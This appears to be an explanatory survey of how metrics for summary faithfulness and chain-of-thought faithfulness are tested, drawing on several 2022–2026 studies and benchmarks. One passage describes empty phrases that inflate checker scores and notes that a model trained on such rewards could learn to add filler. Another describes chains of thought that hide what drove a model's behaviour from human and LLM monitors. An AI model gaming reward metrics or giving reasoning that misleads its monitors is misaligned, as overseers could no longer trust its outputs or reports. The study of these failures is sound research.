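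*BUMP*'s errors were harder to detect than natural ones. Most AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.84 on model-written summaries from the same news source, but between 0.50 and 0.70 on *BUMP*. Errors built from the article's own words were harder to detect than errors that introduced new words. The metrics also ranked differently on the two tests. QuestEval came last of the metrics compared on the model-written summaries but ranked high on most of *BUMP*, so a developer who used only one test would have misjudged it on the other kind of error.

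### Surface cues and empty phrases

A metric can agree with human labels because it detects unsupported statements, or because faithful summaries tend to share more words with their sources. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tried to distinguish between these explanations for six metrics: QuestEval; SummaC-Conv; AlignScore; MiniCheck; UniEval, another trained checker; and GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model prompted to give a score.

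They first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. These included shared word pairs, shared names, similarity of meaning, the proportion of new words, and how much shorter the summary was than its source. The network could not check claims. They called summaries "easy" if the network classified them correctly with reasonable confidence, "hard" if it was confidently wrong, and "medium" otherwise.

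All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and much worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply even on the medium ones. This suggests that the metrics rely partly on the same cues as the network, although label errors could exaggerate the effect. If an annotator has marked a faithful summary as unfaithful, the network's correct prediction counts as a confident mistake, and the summary ends up in the hard group, where even a perfect metric would be marked wrong on it.

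Ramprasad and Wallace's second experiment tested the metrics on edited summaries. In one set, people had already corrected the errors in unfaithful summaries with minimal edits, which should raise a metric's score. Ramprasad and Wallace also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in ways that should not affect the score, such as paraphrasing, simplifying, reordering sentences or swapping in synonyms. They spot-checked the rewrites but acknowledge that some may have introduced errors.

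QuestEval's scores hardly changed after the corrections. Some other metrics' scores changed more after harmless edits than after corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite expressed the same meaning with a "not", for instance when "mistakenly believed" became "did not realize". Only GPT-4o-mini's scores rose consistently after corrections and stayed fairly stable after harmless edits.

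One of the supposedly harmless edits is debatable. It added a true but irrelevant sentence from the source, and four of the metrics raised their scores at least as much as they did for a correction. A metric that reports the share of supported sentences should rise when someone adds another, so the increase is a fault only if the score is meant to show whether the summary is safe to use.

The third experiment found a failure that is harder to excuse. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries and found some that had nothing to do with any particular article. They then tested "the document discusses", which came from that search, and a sentence they wrote themselves, worded slightly differently for each metric, stating that the summary agreed with the document. On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, these phrases alone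 scored on average more than 0.2 above the real summaries. Adding them to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors.

Some individual cases were far worse. Adding the sentence asserting agreement after a claim about the PlayStation 4's British release date raised the claim's AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76. With a cutoff of 0.5, that empty sentence would have turned a rejection into an acceptance. MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. Ramprasad and Wallace label these examples as cherry-picked, so the averages are a better guide to the size of the problem.

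Such phrases can matter even if no normal summary contains them. The word pairs in the fragment were common in summaries that already scored well, and developers also use faithfulness checkers to reward models during training, so a model could learn to add filler. Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding filler often raised scores more than replacing a small summarising model with a much stronger one, so a leaderboard based on these metrics could rank the small model with filler above the stronger model.

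The phrases barely changed GPT-4o-mini's scores, but it had a different weakness. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements, along with summaries that either faithfully repeated those statements or gave the true facts instead. GPT-4o-mini preferred the true but unsupported summary about 3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for similar errors when the article was accurate. Its scores for supported and unsupported summaries were also closer together. In the hospital example, such a judge might accept a summary that replaced an unusual dose in the letter with the standard one.

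### Similar scores, different mistakes

LLM-AggreFact is the best-known benchmark for these checkers. It combines 11 datasets, including summaries, answers to questions and Wikipedia claims. Each item has a document, a claim and a label. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* states that expert annotators supplied the labels. The leaderboard ranks checkers by their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), averaged over the 11 datasets.

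In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared two checkers that led the benchmark in 2024. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a later version of MiniCheck, had a balanced accuracy of 77.4%, and GPT-4-turbo had 76.2%. Yet on 5 of 14 datasets (they split one of the benchmark's 11 into four), fewer than half of the claims flagged by either checker were flagged by both. For example, if two checkers each flag 100 claims and 60 are the same, the overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43%. A developer studying a system's errors would get a substantially different list from each checker.

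Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can also tend toward opposite errors. On ExpertQA, a dataset of long answers to specialist questions, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both scored about 60%. GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and flagged 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 53% and flagged 67%.

These differences matter when a developer uses a checker to measure how often a summarising system makes things up. On one set of interview summaries, human annotators found 19.2% of a system's claims unsupported. GPT-4-turbo flagged 6.3% and an older version of MiniCheck flagged 31.4%, even though their balanced accuracies on that dataset were almost identical. When one unsupported claim was enough to make a whole summary unfaithful, the annotators found 49.0% of summaries unfaithful, compared with 19.2% for GPT-4-turbo and 78.8% for MiniCheck.

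Godbole and Jia found that the checkers also relied on words shared between the claim and the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording. A good summary should paraphrase and combine passages, but the checkers rejected many accurate claims that paraphrased heavily. Checkers that split long documents into chunks had trouble with claims that drew on two distant passages, since no single chunk contained all the evidence.

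Calibrating a checker on labelled examples can correct its estimated failure rate, but some methods make the estimate worse. Godbole and Jia tried the same correction as Rogan and Gladen's formula, measuring a checker's error rates on one system's outputs and applying them to other systems. On news summaries, this increased the average error in the estimated failure rate from 3.9 to 15.3 percentage points. The average error rose to 65.6 points when they measured the checker's error rates on the system with the fewest failures, which provided few examples for measuring sensitivity. Choosing a cutoff that made the checker's failure rate match the human one reduced the average error to 1.9 points, while choosing the cutoff with the best balanced accuracy gave an average error of 14.8. A developer can therefore improve a checker's leaderboard score while making it worse at measuring how often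 a system fails.

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*, found similar disagreements in dialogue and question answering. They tested several types of metric on outputs from 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 was the most reliable, with an average agreement score of 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. Critic, a checker trained on dialogue, scored up to 0.83 on one dialogue benchmark but 0.49 and 0.53 on the two parts of a different benchmark, no better than guessing. Correlations between metrics were mostly weak.

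Apparent agreement between two metrics could be meaningless. On two subsets, the correct answers of a consistency checker and a word-similarity metric overlapped by more than 80%, because both had labelled every output a hallucination and most of the outputs were hallucinations. The metrics also disagreed about some models. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, so they scored low on a metric based on similarity to the source but high on GPT-4 and Critic.

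### Can both rankings be right?

Ramprasad and Wallace found that a prompted model was the most robust metric. In a 2025 workshop paper on answers to questions rather than summaries, Gharsallah and colleagues found that prompted models were the worst at tracking increases in the number of errors.

One study started with 100 questions and reference answers from a Google dataset. For each answer, a pipeline produced a faithful paraphrase and four versions with progressively more errors. In one answer about American independence, 4 July 1776 became 5 August 1776, then the year changed to 1781, and by the last version the colonies had been under Spanish rule. Two evaluators compared a sample of these with versions written by human experts, without knowing which was which. The evaluators mostly had no clear preference, though they agreed little with each other (a kappa of 0.11).

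A good metric's score should fall as the errors increase, so a correlation closer to −1 is better.

| Method | Language model | Correlation with error level |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS claim-splitting pipeline | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 |
| Claim splitting with a separate entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 |
| Claim splitting with a separate entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 |
| Prompted judges | six open models, 4 to 70 billion parameters | −0.62 to −0.74 |

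The table doesn't include GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge, although it did very well in that role for Ramprasad and Wallace. GPT-4o-mini was part of the winning method in both studies, giving the score itself in Ramprasad and Wallace's and splitting and checking the claims in the other study's pipeline. The judges that lost to the pipeline were different models, mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025.

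The choice of model doesn't explain all the differences in score. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.74 as a judge and −0.83 when it only split the claims and an entailment model checked them. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so splitting claims probably helps with this task.

The pipelines' scores correlate better with the error level partly because each score is roughly the proportion of facts that are right, which the test reduces step by step. The average RAGAS score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, and about 20% of the facts were still intact in the most damaged version. A strict judge that, like metric B, dropped to a low score at the first error and stayed there would catch every faulty version, but its correlation with the error level would be only −0.71. The clinic might still prefer that judge. The test's design doesn't fully explain the weaker results of the judges in the study,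 because the pipelines also did better on Kendall's correlation, which uses only rank order, and one judge often marked down correct answers or failed to penalise false ones.

The two studies also tested for opposite faults. Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether scores fall when a text gets worse, and Ramprasad and Wallace tested, among other things, whether scores stay the same when it doesn't. A metric can pass either test and fail the other, as the invented metric that counted unchanged words did. Gharsallah and colleagues say that the findings are compatible and that they didn't test harmless edits. Ramprasad and Wallace didn't include a claim-splitting pipeline among their six metrics. Pipelines with a separate entailment model could well be vulnerable to empty phrases, because SummaC-Conv, which is also built on an entailment model, was vulnerable to them.

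The results therefore suggest that the choice between pipelines and judges depends on what a developer needs to measure. There is some evidence for using a claim-splitting pipeline to measure how much of an answer is right. If the concern is filler or paraphrasing, some evidence favors a prompted model, provided the sources don't contradict what the model already knows. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

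### The leaderboard in November 2026

By 15 November 2026, specialised "decision models" held the top five places on LLM-AggreFact. These models return probabilities for questions with fixed answers instead of writing text. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max led with a balanced accuracy of 79.45%, about two points above the 2024 leader. The fifth-placed model had 78.5%.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for a system that puts questions to three models and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree. They own the company that sells the system, but they fixed it and their plan before running the test, and they published the system's verdict on every claim. Their 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5% contains the scores of the top four published models and roughly that of the fifth. The leaderboard gives no intervals, so the order of its top models means very little.

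A few of the 29,320 claims can decide that order. AggreFact-CNN, the dataset of multi-sentence news summaries, has only 57 unsupported items. GauntletScore flagged 33 of them, and one of its component models alone flagged 21. Those 12 extra items raise sensitivity on that dataset by 21 points, balanced accuracy by half of that, and the average over 11 datasets by 0.96 points, which is about the gap between first and fifth place.

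A high score also doesn't guarantee useful warnings. GauntletScore had a balanced accuracy of 87.8% on RAGTruth, the largest dataset, which contains 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. At the published rates, the system correctly flagged about 1,150 claims and wrongly flagged about 2,280, so only about a third of its warnings were right.

The human labels also contain errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from LLM-AggreFact's datasets and three others. Four language models checked every example, and other prompted models then discarded poorly reasoned disagreements with the human labels. People inspected the 344 examples that were left and judged 117 labels wrong and 159 examples ambiguous, or 6.7% and 9.1% of the 1,749. They found the models at fault in only the remaining 68.

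AggreFact-CNN was among the worst affected. The sample had 47 summaries labelled unsupported before the review and only 21 after it. If the 57 summaries labelled unsupported in the leaderboard's test set are similar, many of the items that separate the top systems may have the wrong label or no clear answer.

Seo and colleagues turned the corrected examples into a new benchmark, ClearFacts. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version fell from second place to fifth among nine checkers, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. These changes may partly come from how the errors were found. People reviewed an example only when a large language model disagreed with its label, so mistakes that those models shared with the annotators stayed in. Seo and colleagues therefore left the four models used to find errors out of the ranking, but other large models probably make some of the same mistakes.

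ClearFacts keeps the yes-or-no format, so a checker can still be right for the wrong reason. If it rejects the hospital summary because it misread a correct sentence about medication, it gets full credit without identifying the false date. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) introduces FINAL, a benchmark that tests whether models can identify the specific errors. On a test like that, the checker would get no credit unless it identified the false date.

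## How can a metric of explanation faithfulness be tested when the model's reasoning cannot be observed?

Readers can check a summary's faithfulness score against the hospital letter it summarizes, but they have no such document for an explanation of a model's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", because researchers can measure it only through substitutes that rest on different assumptions. Researchers have still tested explanation metrics by having experts label explanations and by altering models so that one explanation in a pair should be false.

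### What can a reader tell from the text?

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, and that nobody can supply labelled examples of faithful and unfaithful explanations. They also want testers to ignore the correct answers to the questions a model is explaining. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer may contain the model's mistake, but someone who knows the right answer will tend to prefer the reasoning the model should have used.

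Evidence that explanations help people doesn't show that they are faithful either. In a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Developers still offer evidence of usefulness for new metrics. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its metric selects better chains of thought and detects flawed reasoning. Those are good reasons to use it, but a chain can be sound without being the reasoning that produced the answer.

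Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is strongest against a person who reads one explanation and decides whether it seems right, and weaker against a tester who knows something specific about the model, such as that its answer changes when someone adds a hint. The tester can know this without understanding the whole model, and it may be enough to cast doubt on an explanation.

The text alone can also show that an explanation is incomplete. Suppose a model is asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. It writes that only the grape and the kiwifruit are, then answers 3. The written reasoning doesn't lead to that answer, so it can't be a complete account of how the model got there. If the model writes the same reasoning and answers 2, the reader learns only that this reasoning would have been enough. The model might have counted the fruits, guessed, or remembered the question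 from its training data.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents misleading chains of thought on naturally worded prompts. It similarly concludes that chains of thought are better for flagging unreliable outputs than for certifying sound ones.

A visible flaw in a model's written reasoning may come from the reasoning itself or from an inaccurate report of it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied grade-school mathematics problems whose written steps a program could check. Correct answers and valid steps nearly always occurred together on familiar problems, but did so less consistently on problems that needed longer reasoning than those in training. The paper warns that an invalid written trace doesn't show that no useful reasoning took place inside the model. For the same reason, *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), which looks for patterns in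 chains of thought that accompany failures, makes claims only about behaviour.

An unfaithful chain of thought sometimes has no visible flaw. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks aimed at cases where the chain omits or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Human reviewers and LLM monitors often did no better than chance. This shows that careful reading can fail completely, but not that it usually does, because the tasks were meant to be hard.

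### Seven metrics, one question

Most explanation metrics therefore change something and measure the effect, rather than judging the text by reading it. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) compares seven of these metrics, and the question about fruit comes from one of its tasks.

Suppose the model can answer 2 or 3. It writes, "A countertop is a kitchen surface, not a fruit. A grape is a fruit. A kiwifruit is a fruit. That makes two." It then gives the answer 2 a probability of 0.90. Four of the metrics involve altering this chain of thought and having the model answer again.

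Early answering cuts off part of a model's chain of thought, a third of it in Zaman and Srivastava's version, and counts the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This assumes that the model needs the reasoning it writes down, which is doubtful for easy questions. A model may be able to count two fruits without writing anything, so its chain could describe that count accurately and still fail the test.

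The adding-mistakes test inserts an error into the chain, for example by changing "not a fruit" to "also a fruit". If the chain is faithful, the model should follow the error and change its answer to 3. A model that detects the error and still answers 2 gets a low score, even if its original chain accurately described its reasoning.

The filler tokens method replaces the whole chain of reasoning with dots. A language model does more computation with every token it processes, so a chain might help just by allowing more computation. The dots still allow some of that extra computation but remove the content. Assuming the content matters, the answer should change.

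Paraphrasing rewords the chain without changing its meaning. In this test, the answer should stay the same if the chain is faithful, assuming the model uses the chain's meaning and not its wording. A model that ignored its chain entirely would get a perfect score on this metric and zero on the other three.

Each of the four can give a yes-or-no verdict or a graded score. Zaman and Srivastava's graded score is the change in the probability of the original answer or, for paraphrasing, 1 minus that change. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

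| Change to the chain | Probability of "2" afterwards | Yes-or-no verdict | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | unfaithful | 0.15 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.40 | faithful | 0.50 |
| Filler tokens | 0.60 | unfaithful | 0.30 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.88 | faithful | 0.98 |

These verdicts all concern the same chain, and they conflict because each metric tests a different kind of dependence on the text.

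The counterfactual edits metric, which applies to explanations that a model gives after its answer, changes the question instead. Zaman and Srivastava's version inserts a random adjective or adverb, so "kiwifruit" might become "wooden kiwifruit". If the answer drops to 1 and the explanation never mentions "wooden", the metric counts the explanation as unfaithful. The assumption is that a faithful explanation mentions whatever changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava dispute a similar assumption in a later paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026). They argue that when a model follows a hint without mentioning it in its chain of thought, the omission doesn't by itself prove the chain unfaithful.

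Simulatability uses a second model to predict the first model's answer twice, once from the question alone and once from the question and the explanation. The score is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. The metric is based on the assumption that a faithful explanation makes a model more predictable, but an unfaithful explanation can do so too, as long as it points to the first model's answer.

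Finally, CC-SHAP compares what influenced a model's answer with what influenced its explanation. It applies SHAP, a standard method for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to an output, once to the answer and once to the words of the explanation, then measures how closely the two patterns match. If "countertop" had the most influence on the answer but hardly any on the explanation, the score would be low. This assumes that an answer and a faithful explanation of it depend on the same parts of the question. But both could depend on the same words even if the explanation misstates how the model used them.

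### Asking two experts

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relies on human judgements of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg had ruled out. The researchers gave 378 questions on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions to four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them. The researchers collected more than 1,000 chains of thought, and two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful, judging more than 300 to be unfaithful.

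In the first round, the experts worked separately and recorded whether each chain was faithful, how confident they were, and, for unfaithful chains, the reason and the steps responsible. In the second, they discussed every case where they had disagreed or felt unsure, and tried to persuade each other. In the third, they checked each other's labels until they agreed, and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. The final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject.

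The instructions told annotators to judge whether the chain reflected the model's internal reasoning, and not whether the answer was correct. Since they couldn't see any internal reasoning, they looked for signs in the text. The discussions produced eight such signs, in two groups:

- Post-hoc reasoning, where the model seems to argue for an answer it already has. The signs are arguing mainly for the chosen option, barely analysing the other options, revising earlier conclusions to fit the answer, and expressing confidence without support.
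- Spurious reasoning, where the steps don't connect the question to the answer. The signs are skipping essential steps, reversing a conclusion without explanation, giving weak or irrelevant reasons, and writing mostly incoherent steps.

Skipped steps were the most common sign, at 24% of the total. The signs are hard to interpret, however, because a chain that skips steps may be an accurate report if the model reached its answer without those steps. Conversely, in the example from Angdembay and colleagues, the clean derivation that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for a hinted answer shows none of the eight signs.

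Shen and colleagues' published examples have the same difficulty. One question asks for the surname of a New Yorker called Bernie who became famous for a controversial act in the mid-1980s. The model correctly chose Goetz but supported the answer with a garbled account of a subway incident. The annotators marked the chain unfaithful because it gave no reason for the final decision, but it did give the reason that Goetz best matched the description. The garbled details suggest that the model's memory of the case was poor, but that memory could still have led it to the name.

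Another example asks what "coma" originally stood for. The model correctly answered that it was never an abbreviation, because the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep". The annotators labelled the chain unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, although it's hard to find a reversal in it. They may have thought that a word with a Greek meaning must "stand for" something. If so, they were judging the argument rather than how the model arrived at its answer.

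High agreement between annotators doesn't resolve such doubts. Suppose two annotators each mark 30 of 100 chains as unfaithful but overlap on only 15. They disagree on 30 chains, and their kappa is 0.29. They then discuss those 30 until they agree on 25, and discard the other five. Their kappa rises to 1, although neither has learned anything new about the model. A kappa calculated after discussion mostly shows that the annotators now apply the same rules.

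Agreement between two people who share a checklist is useful evidence of reliability. Without shared rules, the labels would be partly noise, and no metric could match them well. But by Campbell and Fiske's standard, this agreement is weak evidence of validity, because the two people are using nearly the same method. An LLM judge with that checklist isn't very different either, and Shen and colleagues' evaluation prompt for language models defines unfaithfulness through the same two groups. Discarding the unresolved cases may also have removed some of those where the text was least informative.

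Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal process can't be observed, but argue that unfaithfulness often leaves visible signs that can serve as practical substitutes. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but their support for it is weak. The works they cite include Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, which argues that people can't judge faithfulness at all, and "Faith and faithfulness", an article from the journal *Faith and Philosophy*. They leave it to future work to find out whether the signs match what happens inside the models.

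Someone could test the hypothesis by creating chains that are unfaithful for a known reason and counting how many show the signs. Until then, the labels are best understood as expert opinions about whether a chain looks like genuine reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues, who re-analysed the labels, think the annotators could probably also see whether each answer was correct.

The labels are also limited because they are all-or-nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg expect strictly faithful explanations to be almost impossible, because any explanation loses information by simplifying the process. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. Shen and colleagues use only two categories, so a chain that is right about three of the model's four reasons has to go into one or the other.

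### Planting a bad explanation

Researchers can instead test a metric on pairs of explanations created so that one is more faithful than the other. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) introduced a measure for such tests, called diagnosticity. The study used heat maps, which score each word of an input by its importance to the model's decision.

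Faithfulness metrics can disagree about which explanation is best. In one example, a small model classified the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive, and four methods each produced a heat map to explain why. One metric ranked the heat map from a method called LIME first and the one from word omission last. Another metric reversed those two rankings.

If F is a metric, and u is a more faithful explanation than v, the diagnosticity of F is

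D(F) = P(F scores u as more faithful than v, given that u is more faithful than v).

In practice, a faithfulness metric can be tested on pairs of explanations where the more faithful one is already known, by measuring the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Chan and colleagues admit that this is paradoxical, because building the pairs requires knowing which explanation is more faithful, which is what the metrics are supposed to measure.

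For each input, Chan and colleagues paired a heat map u, from an established method that examines the model, with a heat map v that gave every word a random importance between 0 and 1. Even if the established method is poor, its output depends on the model, unlike random numbers. They also proved that if each pair has at least a 1 − ε chance of being in the right order, the diagnosticity is off by at most ε. With an ε of 0.05, for example, a measured value of 0.77 would mean a true value between 0.72 and 0.82. They assume that ε is small but don't measure it.

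The study tested six metrics on BERT, a language model from 2018, and on a simpler neural network, using film reviews and news articles. Each combination of model and dataset had 8,000 pairs. The best metric was "comprehensiveness", which measures how far the model's confidence falls when the heat map's highest-ranked words are removed. It ordered 77% of the pairs correctly for BERT and 76% for the simpler network.

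Telling a real method's heat maps from random ones is an easy test, though, and a metric that passes it may still fail to tell a faithful explanation from a convincing but false one. Comprehensiveness may also have had an unfair advantage. Word omission, one of the methods that supplied the better heat maps, scores each word by how far the model's confidence falls when that word is removed. Comprehensiveness also works by removing words, so the method and the metric are to some extent built to agree.

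*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes a further problem with removing words. A sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model may process it differently from the original. The model's confidence could then drop because the sentence is strange rather than because the missing words were important.

### Same answer, different reasons

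Random words can't pass for an explanation the way random numbers can pass for a heat map, so Zaman and Srivastava needed false explanations that were sensible and well written. They produced these by changing facts a model had learned.

Take the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" and two copies of a model. One copy is edited to hold that the capital is Berlin, the other that it is London. Both should answer no. "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. The tester gives the Berlin copy both explanations and checks whether the metric scores the Berlin one higher. The result is the share of pairs for which

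F(Berlin copy, Berlin explanation) > F(Berlin copy, London explanation).

This design is clever because a reader has no reason to find one explanation more plausible than the other. It also avoids an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many earlier tests, that two models reason alike if they make the same predictions. Here, two copies give the same answer for reasons the tester has chosen.

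In the fruit question, one copy learns that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture. It should still answer 2, but it would count the countertop and the kiwifruit. The other tasks were checking facts, completing analogies between cities and countries, and answering multi-step questions. In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt and used explanations written to match the edits instead of the models' own.

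The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B, two small models from 2024. The baseline for guessing is 0.5.

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
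| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP (chain of thought) | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP (after the answer) | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

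No metric was significantly better than guessing in every comparison. Paraphrasing came closest. It scored above 0.5 in all eight, but the difference was statistically significant in only five, and some of the margins were tiny. No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on the multi-step questions. There were only 200 of these, so a score had to reach about 0.57 to be significant, and the test could have missed a modest ability.

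Some metrics did well with one model and badly with the other. On fact checking, the filler tokens metric scored 0.824 with Qwen and 0.280 with Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that part of the problem is unfamiliar input, since an explanation cut off mid-sentence can confuse a model whether or not it was faithful.

The graded scores also have their own weakness, because they measure the size of the change in probability but ignore its direction. Suppose a model assigns its answer a probability of 0.80 when given only dots. The faithful explanation raises this to 0.95, and the unfaithful one lowers it to 0.60. The changes are 0.15 and 0.20, so the filler-tokens metric would give the unfaithful explanation a higher score because it conflicts with the model's beliefs.

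Larger models didn't make the results more consistent. In a separate comparison of Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the score for paraphrasing rose from 0.741 to 0.847 to 0.936 on counting, but fell from 0.711 to 0.582 to 0.396 on analogies.

### When a tie counts as a failure

The formula counts a success only when the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, so a tie is a failure, and a metric that gives every explanation the same score gets 0.000. A metric that is wrong every time would also get 0.000, but it would be useful because anyone could reverse its results.

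Yes-or-no metrics produce many ties, so one that passed explanations at random would score well below 0.5. If it passes each explanation with probability p, it ranks the faithful one higher only when it passes that one and fails the other. This happens with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

Chan and colleagues had already encountered this problem. Under one of their metrics, a heat map passes only if removing its top-ranked word changes the model's decision. With recent methods, that happened at most 14% of the time, so the metric did not distinguish between heat maps in up to 86% of cases. Its average diagnosticity was 8% for BERT and 10% for the simpler network.

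In Zaman and Srivastava's test, ties probably explain nearly all of the zeros for counterfactual edits. An explanation fails this metric only if an inserted word changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention that word. Both explanations in a pair were written beforehand, so neither is likely to contain a randomly chosen word, and both get the same result. Simulatability has a similar problem because both explanations lead to the same answer and should help an observer equally. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether these two metrics can detect an unfaithful explanation.

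Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no and graded versions of the four metrics that alter a chain. The graded versions did better on every task, so the researchers concluded that graded scores are more diagnostic. On fact checking with Qwen, the yes-or-no version of the filler tokens metric scored 0.008 and the graded version scored 0.824. Some of this improvement is because graded scores break ties.

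It is hard to say how much ties lowered the published scores, because those scores don't separate ties from wrong decisions. If a tie counted as half a success, as it does in AUROC, a strict score of D could rise to at most (1 + D)/2, which would happen if every failure had been a tie.

| Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | Yes-or-no, strict | Yes-or-no, highest possible with half credit | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
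| Early answering | 0.030 | 0.515 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | 0.008 | 0.504 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.074 | 0.537 | 0.493 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.278 | 0.639 | 0.561 |

The graded versions of early answering and filler tokens would still be ahead, so their advantage on this task is real. For adding mistakes and paraphrasing, how ties are treated could explain the whole difference and might even hide an advantage for the yes-or-no version.

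Ties also affect the evidence that the results don't depend on how the models were edited. Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, which changes a model's internal parameters instead of its prompt. On fact checking, the metrics' scores under the two methods had a correlation of 0.91, which they call strong agreement. But most of that correlation comes from simulatability and counterfactual edits, which score close to zero under both methods. For the other six scores, the published figures give a correlation of −0.37. With MEMIT, the score for filler tokens fell from 0.824 to 0.459, and the score for early answering fell from 0.752 to 0.484. Both also fell to about 0.5 when Qwen wrote its own explanations. The two best results on fact checking therefore seem to depend on combining facts in the prompt with explanations written to match them.

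### Did the edits work?

Planted labels need checking as much as human labels do. If the Berlin copy still represents Paris as the capital of France, neither explanation is faithful to it, and the test is meaningless.

On fact checking, the answer can suggest whether the edit worked. An unedited model would say that Paris is the capital, so a "no" suggests that the edit succeeded. The answer can't show this on counting and analogies, because both copies of the model are meant to give the same one. For example, a model that ignored its new facts would count the grape and the kiwifruit and still answer 2. This design keeps the comparison fair, but it also hides failed edits.

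Zaman and Srivastava therefore checked the edits another way, by measuring each explanation's perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. If an edit has worked, the explanation that matches it should be more predictable to the edited model than the one that doesn't. This was true for nearly all the pairs in fact checking, fewer in counting and multi-step questions, and less than half in analogies. Zaman and Srivastava think the new facts in the analogies conflicted with very familiar ones, such as which city is a country's capital.

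Wrong labels can make any metric look worse than it is. Suppose a share q of the pairs is in the wrong order, and the metric orders pairs correctly with probability d, whether or not the label is right. If there are no ties, its measured diagnosticity will be

(1 − q) × d + q × (1 − d).

A metric with a d of 0.8 would score 0.62 if 30% of the labels were wrong. If half were wrong, every metric would score 0.5.

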